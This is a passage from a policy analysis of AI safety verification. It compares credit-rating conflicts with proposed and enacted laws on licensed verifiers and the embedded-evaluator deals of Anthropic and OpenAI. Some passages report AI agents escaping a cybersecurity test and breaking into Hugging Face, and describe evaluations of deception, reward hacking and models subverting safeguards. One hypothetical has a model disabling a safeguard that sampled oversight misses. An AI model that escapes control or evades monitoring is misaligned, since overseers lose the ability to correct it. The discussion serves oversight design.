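The switch to issuer-pays let researchers test whether ratings depend on who pays for them. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared their ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came among bonds that were expected to bring S&P higher fees or had weaker credit, where issuers had more to gain from a generous rating.

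This is better evidence than most studies of company auditors can offer, because the payer changed and Moody's provides a comparison for the same bonds. It still doesn't prove that S&P's new ratings were too high. S&P may have been too harsh before, or it may have learned more about companies once they became clients. Samuel Bonsall (2014), who studied the same period, found signs that issuer-paid ratings contained more useful information about companies' prospects. Inside information would also help most in rating weaker companies, so better information could explain the pattern across bonds too. S&P could also have learned more and become more lenient at the same time.

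Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) tested how competition affects credit ratings by studying the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from about a tenth to about a third in the decade before the crisis, faster in some industries than in others. Where its share grew more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, by between a tenth and half of a notch for a typical increase in Fitch's share. Their ratings also became worse at predicting defaults and matched the bonds' market prices less closely. This loss of accuracy suggests that the older agencies were not merely correcting excessive caution.

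But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) found that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between industries.

Competition had the opposite effect in insurance. A.M. Best had long dominated the rating of American insurers when S&P entered the market. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) found that S&P applied stricter standards than Best for a comparable rating. Insurers that were unusually sound for their Best rating went to S&P to prove it. A strict newcomer can therefore win clients if those clients' own customers care about the difference. Similarly, an AI developer might choose the strictest verifier to impress hospitals or banks.

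A second opinion may not help if the client chooses both raters, but it seems more useful when someone other than the client pays for it. John Griffin, Jordan Nickerson and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2013) studied complex bundles of debt from the years before the 2008 financial crisis and found that AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. If issuers had simply been shopping for the better rating, slices with one rating should have defaulted more often, since a lone rating suggests that the other agency refused to give AAA. The three concluded that each agency had loosened its standards to match its competitor. By contrast, Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began rating it too.

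### The case for licensed verifiers

Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) want certifiers to compete, but under a government licence that they can lose. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which criticises the idea, traces it to three related proposals. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold to public safety goals. She wrote one version with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation.

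In Fathom's version, the government decides which outcomes count as safe enough, IVOs work out how to test for them, and developers choose an IVO and submit to its checks. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that the builder, the tester and the body setting the standard would be separate organisations. An IVO would examine the models with its own tools, which is more demanding than confirming that a company has followed its own written procedures.

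The best argument for this design is that an elected government would decide how much risk is acceptable, while private verifiers with the relevant expertise would design the tests. Legislators know less about frontier models than the people who build them, and a test written into law could be useless a year later. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensing verifiers for this reason. Private verifiers could pay enough to hire scarce specialists, and a new firm with a better test could enter the market without waiting for an agency to revise its rules.

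Competition on cost would even be desirable if the government could measure the outcome well. Suppose a regulator allowed self-driving cars one serious crash per ten million miles. It could license several verifiers, let each devise its own tests, and count serious crashes at the end of the year. A verifier that found a cheaper way to meet the target would deserve more business, and one that certified cars that kept exceeding the limit would lose its licence.

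Scholl expects competition to work badly for AI. Verifiers would have to meet the government's minimum standard, but he thinks they would otherwise compete on speed and cost, because "anything else is bad business". Some of the developers' customers might prefer a light-touch verifier, since they wouldn't bear all the harm from a disaster. He notes that assigning verifiers randomly would make it harder for developers to shop for lenient ones, but would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods.

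Fathom replies that the government could revoke a bad verifier's licence. In its statement on a federal bill for licensing IVOs, it praises the power to do so when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

Licensing does fix one weakness in the argument that fear for their reputation restrains auditors, because an auditor loses even the clients who want leniency if the government revokes its licence. For the auditor with two equal clients in the earlier example, the break-even chance of discovery falls from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. Losing a licence matters most to firms with few clients, and AI verifiers will have few.

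The threat of losing a licence still depends on someone discovering the bad work. Unlike crashes, catastrophes are too rare to count. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lax verifier's clients have a 2 per cent chance. There is a 74 per cent chance that neither group causes one in ten years, so the government would probably see two perfect records even though one verifier had allowed twice the risk. If a catastrophe did happen, revoking a licence would come too late for the victims.

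Fathom concedes part of this. It thinks verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it says a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary part "more naturally than the mandatory one". The distinction makes sense because ordinary harms produce lawsuits and insurance claims that reveal which verifiers are careless. But it also means that the argument for competition is weakest for catastrophic risks, where supporters most want a verifier.

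Governments may also hesitate to revoke a licence when there are few other verifiers. Scholl says governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms, for fear of leaving companies with too little choice. A regulator can instead suspend part of a firm's business, though this can take years. In 2015 the Securities and Exchange Commission barred S&P for a year from rating a common type of commercial mortgage security, after finding that it had misled investors about how it rated some of them in 2011.

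### The federal FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led the introduction of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsors want one national standard instead of different rules in each state, so it could displace some state laws if enacted.

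The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate checks, one of which is an annual outside audit. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to hire an auditor to report whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The developer could pay for the audit, but the fee couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other.

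The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety framework and precautions were good enough, including for models used only internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and write rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. The section on annual audits explicitly bans fees that depend on results, but the section on IVOs does not, so the Under Secretary would have to add such a ban.

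Several provisions would weaken the developer's control. The IVO would decide how often to report, at least every six months, and would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't commission an assessment and then withhold it. The IVO could demand access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its report would have to describe any limits on what it saw. The developer could remove sensitive passages from the public version, but federal and participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review those cuts.

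The licence rules also make it in an IVO's interest to report problems. The Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if a model it had verified fell short of acceptable risk reduction. But the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check whether earlier findings hold up, which would reveal weak work before a disaster did.

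The bill does less to prevent developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. The developer would choose among licensed IVOs, and each IVO would propose its own tests and measures, so the developer could compare their strictness before signing a contract. Risk reduction is "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, the chance to choose among differing honest opinions creates the bias.

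IVOs would also be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing proof that the IVO's deliberate misconduct had caused it. This protection has a practical reason: a small testing firm could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But fear of lawsuits is one of the main restraints on company auditors, and under the bill, IVOs would be restrained mostly by their licences.

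There may not be enough IVOs at first for developers to shop around. The duty to hire one could begin a year after the government licensed the first IVO with room for a client, even if no others existed. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on the number of IVOs and their independence from the industry.

### California and Connecticut

LawAI reports that SB 813, California's bill on IVOs, failed, but the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 laws, approved by the governor on 9 September. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says that it takes effect on 1 January.

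LawAI is right, however, that the promised protection from lawsuits didn't become law. The digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model. Someone injured by the model would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

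Removing the shield also reduced the incentive to shop around for a certifier. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that issuers bought credit ratings partly because financial regulations gave privileges to highly rated debt, so a rating was valuable even if nobody trusted it. A certificate that protected a developer in court would have had the same kind of value. But the shield was also the main reason for developers to hire an IVO, which SB 813 doesn't require, so fewer may now do so.

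California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must report each year on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The working groups that help the agency identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the industry will have some influence over the tests.

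A companion law covers AI auditors more generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. People can report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove offenders from the registry. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest contains neither fixed period, so an auditor may still hope to be hired by the company soon after the audit. Instead, it describes a general ban on auditing a company when a tie to it would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

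Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from July 2027 to June 2030 with no more than five IVOs. Each applicant must propose its own definition of acceptable risk, measurable targets and a policy on conflicts of interest. The law doesn't specify who pays, but a company that volunteers would presumably pay the IVO it chooses.

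A Connecticut certificate can be used as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the IVO checked. It gives a company no defence against the state. A company that misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required can't rely on the certificate at all. The department may withdraw its approval if a verified model causes the harm that the programme was meant to prevent and the IVO's methods were at fault. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) records that the amendment adding this pilot also removed a separate "safe harbor program" from the bill.

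The pilot may produce some of the first real evidence on licensed AI verifiers. But the state must evaluate it by the end of 2028, after only 18 months of operation, and the companies that join will probably be unusually confident of passing.

### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois has gone further than California or Connecticut by making outside audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an independent annual audit of large AI developers. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Only the state's attorney general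 can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The developer hires the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Under both rules, the auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year.

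The Illinois audit also checks compliance, so a company with weak safety rules could pass by following them. Whether a company ran the tests it promised is usually clearer than whether its model is safe enough, which limits both the damage a lenient auditor can do and the value a strict one can add. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* includes the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks among the practices a developer's safety framework covers, but the developer writes that framework.

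Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early enough but couldn't find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

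The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's SB 813 uses nearly the same wording but omits "financial", and separately allows the company being assessed to pay for the assessment. The European definition appears stricter, but it leaves unclear whether an ordinary fee counts as dependence. A firm that gets a quarter of its income from one developer, as Alder does from Northgate, might or might not qualify as independent, depending on who interprets the definition.

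The developer chooses its checker under every one of these arrangements, as the table shows.

| Law, bill or code | Status in October 2026 | Who chooses and can replace the checker | Who pays | Government approval of the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill in committee | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | None |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Bill in committee | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer, under rules not yet written | Licence, which the government can revoke |
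| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, with IVO criteria due by 2028 and the registry by 2029 | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Developer may pay, whatever the result | Designation as an IVO, and registration for auditors |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted, starts July 2027 | Developer, from up to five IVOs | Not specified | Approval, which the state can revoke |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, audits start in 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | None |
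| EU Code of Practice | In effect, but voluntary | Developer | Not specified, but the evaluator can't depend on the developer financially | None |

None of the American laws in the table has yet required a developer to undergo an audit, so there is still time to add rules against shopping for lenient auditors, and some developers have asked for them. Fathom reports that Anthropic's policy proposals include pooled funding and safeguards against such shopping, whereas OpenAI's would let each developer hire its own auditor.

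Lawmakers could make it harder to shop for a lenient verifier while still letting developers choose. They could require Northgate to disclose every verifier it had approached about a model and to publish every assessment it had commissioned, as Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro recommend for ratings. The FRONTIER Act's provisions on IVOs, SB 813 and the Connecticut pilot also lack a disclosure rule like the one for companies that drop their auditors. A developer could switch from a strict verifier to a more lenient one under any of them, and the public might learn only that a different verifier wrote the next report.

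## Fees, access and publication rights of outside AI evaluators

Until audits become compulsory, American AI developers and their evaluators can agree on almost any terms. In the autumn of 2026, two of the largest developers made very different arrangements. Anthropic hired Accenture, a consulting company with revenue of about $70 billion a year, and pays it to evaluate models from inside Anthropic. OpenAI let in four much smaller organisations, at least two of which take no fee. Anthropic's arrangement has the more obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI kept a good deal of control over evaluators it doesn't pay.

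### The promise of employee-like access

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to have independent observers evaluate Anthropic's most powerful models. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI was under pressure because a group of its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of entities to control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

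Later that month, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro reports that when OpenAI announced its pilot in November, it said the work supported its commitment under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

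The accord's commitment to independent assessment is easier to keep than Altman's pledge, because a company can arrange an assessment without giving anyone an employee's access. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI cited the accord but not the pledge, and he suspects the company of retreating from the pledge. In the pilot, the four organisations will investigate particular questions about OpenAI's models and tests. This isn't an audit in the strict sense, because there is no agreed standard that OpenAI could pass or fail.

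### Fees and other business

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and "red-teaming", or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, as it had proposed in June.

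The fee may matter less to Accenture than its size suggests. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would amount to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue. A scandal would hurt a firm that large much more than losing one client would. The same was true of Arthur Andersen, but the partner in charge of its Enron audit still had a lot to lose if Enron left. Faculty's managers could be in a similar position if the Anthropic contract becomes a large part of their unit's work.

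Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture now advertises a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" to its clients, and the two companies have launched a cybersecurity product together. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that no company uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than Accenture.

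Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude, the model it is supposed to evaluate. If its evaluators published an alarming report, some of those businesses might postpone their projects or choose another model. Pooled funding wouldn't solve this problem, because Accenture could lose that business even if a government paid for the entire evaluation.

Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform its evaluations. Accenture also has a reason to look hard for faults, because its own staff rely on Claude and its clients may blame it if something goes wrong. But this gives it more reason to report faults to Anthropic than to the public. Its incentive to look for faults is also weakest for the gravest dangers, such as a model escaping human control, because most of the victims would have no connection to Accenture.

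The four organisations in OpenAI's pilot have different financial arrangements. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment for itself or its staff, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and temporary workspace. METR likewise does not accept compensation for evaluating companies' models, and it is talking to Anthropic about joining the embedded work there at METR's own expense.

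It isn't clear whether Apollo Research or Goodfire charges for the pilot, but OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment to all its outside assessors.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help find the causes of bad behaviour and correct it. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value keeping it separate, but they might still sell to OpenAI one day, which gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with it.

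Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but that would not make Goodfire a good judge of them. If Goodfire helped repair a training run and then reported on whether the run was safe, it would be checking its own work, as Andersen did at Enron.

### Ties without a fee

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing developers' money, so its remaining ties to them suggest how far such a refusal can go. METR says its past partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell model use. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes says that several developers provide this access even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them. A developer could therefore make METR's ordinary research harder by withdrawing access, without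 cancelling any evaluation.

The earlier comparison between what an overseer loses by being honest and what it risks by being exposed still applies when the loss would be access instead of profit. Suppose Alder took computing worth $400,000 from Northgate instead of its $400,000 fee. It would need donors to pay salaries, and if Northgate withdrew the computing, those donors could replace it by buying time on models already on sale. But they couldn't buy Alder further access to Northgate's unreleased model. Losing that access could be worse than losing a fee for an evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing models early.

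Developers also depend on evaluators. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims gains more from an evaluator known for refusing money than from one it pays, and shutting that evaluator out would attract unwelcome attention. METR can also study models after their release without the developer's cooperation, and sometimes does. It may therefore have more bargaining power than an unknown firm of the same size.

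Donations can also tie an evaluator to AI developers. In *Why donate?*, METR calls independent funding crucial to pursuing the most promising research. But METR is open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers. Barnes says that it excludes senior decision-makers and keeps such gifts below half of its funding. That limit is high compared with the 10 or 15 per cent of fees at which auditors in other fields start to worry about a single client. The comparison is a little unfair, because many separate donors can't threaten METR as one client could. However, employees of AI developers often own shares in their companies, so many of those donors could lose money from the same unfavourable report.

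Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to The Straits Times, METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because it doesn't rule out funding from Anthropic's investors or non-executive staff. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

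These links affect how independent METR appears. A reader might worry that METR will be too kind when it assesses Anthropic, or too hard on OpenAI because it competes with Anthropic.

### Choosing evaluators and inviting them back

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Security checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. Having OpenAI screen for conflicts of interest is stranger, because it has little reason to object to conflicts that work in its favour. It might turn away a researcher with friends at Anthropic and accept one who hopes to work at OpenAI. An outside body could screen for conflicts of interest and leave OpenAI to check for security risks.

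Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce also hopes to study how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Because this access is attractive to a research laboratory, it gives OpenAI the kind of leverage a paying client has when a contract is renewable. Transluce may be writing its first report while OpenAI decides how much to show it next time. OpenAI could have reduced this leverage by fixing the terms of the second assessment before the first began.

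Anthropic's agreement with Accenture isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Several evaluators could check one another's findings, and Accenture would depend less on Anthropic if it did similar work for other developers. But Anthropic could also shift work to whichever evaluator was easiest to deal with. A rule requiring Anthropic to announce and explain any large cut in an evaluator's work would make this harder to hide.

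### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They should be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to staff. In September, however, many details were still undecided, and Anthropic noted that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

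OpenAI's evaluators published more specific and much narrower terms. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. They will examine the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They can run some of their own tests on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI will show them selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier runs, and documents setting out its case that its models are safe.

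Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This helps because a developer may hesitate to withhold an important record if it knows the refusal will become public, and because readers can judge whether the evaluator saw enough.

Apollo's project is larger, with six researchers working at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it under human control:

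- Training didn't reward subversion.
- Demanding tests don't provoke it.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo will receive relevant code and training data, along with results from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good performance. It can also query versions of a model saved partway through training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

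The limit on periods matters most for the claim about internal use. Suppose Northgate's staff used a model for 12 months, the model tried to disable a safeguard in one of those months, and Alder saw complete records for four. If the four months were picked at random, Alder would have a two-in-three chance of missing the attempt. If Northgate influenced the choice of months, the chance could be higher. Alder could therefore honestly report finding no attempts without having grounds to conclude that there had been none.

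METR has a narrower subject but more freedom within it. It will set its own priorities as it looks for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that evaluators would ideally have similar access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. METR also expects to test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems detect bad behaviour, but the two were still discussing the scope of that work when OpenAI announced the pilot.

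Several safety researchers accused OpenAI of breaking Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both criticisms and OpenAI's reply that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was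 giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about access. Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo also thinks a truly independent assessment would need employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has abandoned the promise or is approaching it in stages, but the terms of the second Transluce assessment should provide some evidence.

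OpenAI has legitimate reasons to be careful about sharing internal messages with outside evaluators. The messages presumably include personnel disputes, business plans and details that would help someone steal a model, and an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally pass secrets between them. Most of these concerns justify background checks, confidentiality agreements and barring evaluators from certain channels. They seem a weaker justification for excluding evaluators from every internal conversation about the models they are assessing.

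Access also depends on having enough time to use it. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. They had so much material that they handed a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones has a conflict of its own here, which it discloses. Its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

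### Talking to employees

An evaluator who reads only the files a company provides will mostly learn what the company already thinks is relevant. Employees can tell the evaluator which test everyone distrusts or which alarm their colleagues ignore. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

Apollo's researchers may speak to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to others. If someone it hasn't authorised approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They must also take follow-up questions about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae. But an employee with a complaint about their manager's safety decisions may not want the company to know that they went to Apollo, so these rules could especially deter people with the most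 damaging information from sharing it.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If Apollo has logs showing the gap, it can report the gap, subject to redactions. If it doesn't have the logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that it asked for confirmation and didn't get it, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

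Some rule of this kind is sensible, because employees can be mistaken or bear grudges, and an evaluator shouldn't publish a serious accusation on one person's word. Journalists also seek confirmation before they publish, but they can get it from a second employee. Under a strict reading of Apollo's terms, a conversation with a second employee might not count as independent proof. Apollo's agreement would be stronger if the same account given separately by two employees counted as proof, or if OpenAI had to give reasons to an outside referee when it refused to confirm something.

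### What the evaluators can publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other information that isn't public. Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions made a meaningful difference to its conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports on similar terms. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

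A ban on removing unfavourable findings is worth having but difficult to enforce. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so OpenAI could usually give a legitimate reason for cutting a passage that also embarrassed it. Even the person requesting the cut might not know whether confidentiality or embarrassment mattered more. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's conclusion without the evidence they would need to check it.

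The other, more serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report will cover only released models. Apollo and others wanted embedded evaluation partly so that outsiders could examine models before their release. Transluce can do so, but it can't tell the public what it finds.

The restriction could also make a truthful report misleading. Suppose Northgate's tests catch 90 per cent of deceptive answers from a model already on sale, but only 50 per cent from the stronger model its engineers use internally. Alder could publish the first figure but not the second. Careful readers would notice that the report covered only released models, but many others would probably conclude that Northgate's tests work well. OpenAI could avoid this problem and still keep its commercial secrets by allowing publication when it releases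 the model, or after a fixed delay if it never does.

Transluce will give its complete findings, including results left out of the published version, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone at OpenAI besides its managers will see them. How well this protects the evaluation depends partly on who sits on the committee. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI and can then take it to OpenAI's executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can also complain to the committee directly. This is better than a contract that leaves every dispute to the manager whose work the evaluator is criticising. But the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment, and the terms don't oblige it to tell the public anything.

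Some evaluators publish their findings separately from the developer. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks before their release, has published reports on some of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Separate publication makes it harder for a developer to quote only the reassuring parts of an assessment in its own safety documents.

### Rules proposed for independent evaluators

Evaluators have tried to prevent the worst of these arrangements by agreeing on minimum conditions. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, includes a requirement for sufficient access and resources. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, meets that requirement by testing model versions as close as possible to the one the public will use, with the same tools and settings. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe the conditions it works under.

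A standard like this can expose a bad arrangement more easily than it can prevent one. SecureBio reportedly had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, while AEF-1 states that 20 are often necessary. An evaluator given so little time can accept the work and disclose the limit, or refuse it, knowing that no outsider might then test the model before release. Accepting is often better for the public, but if evaluators always accept, developers have little reason to allow more time. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months are long enough by AEF-1's measure, although both evaluators have more to examine.

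More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for stricter conditions in an open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. They wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, this meant at a minimum that frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that the evaluator's rewards shouldn't depend on its findings.

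The researchers didn't require evaluators to refuse all fees, so Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture could meet their standard. The companies' other business together is a much clearer problem, because a joint business group and a jointly launched product are significant by any ordinary meaning of the word.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed overlapping rules on auditors' equity in the companies they audit, cooling-off periods and non-audit services. The table applies these proposals to the two arrangements.

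| Proposed condition | Accenture at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No ownership or control by an AI developer | Met | Met, although OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
| No other significant business with the developer | Not met | METR takes no money from developers, but Goodfire's task resembles consulting |
| No payment that depends on findings | Compatible with direct funding, if the contract rules it out | Met by METR and Transluce, and promised by OpenAI for any assessor it pays |
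| Limits on equity and on moving between employers | Would have to cover Faculty's evaluators and their managers | For Transluce, depends on its own policy and OpenAI's screening |
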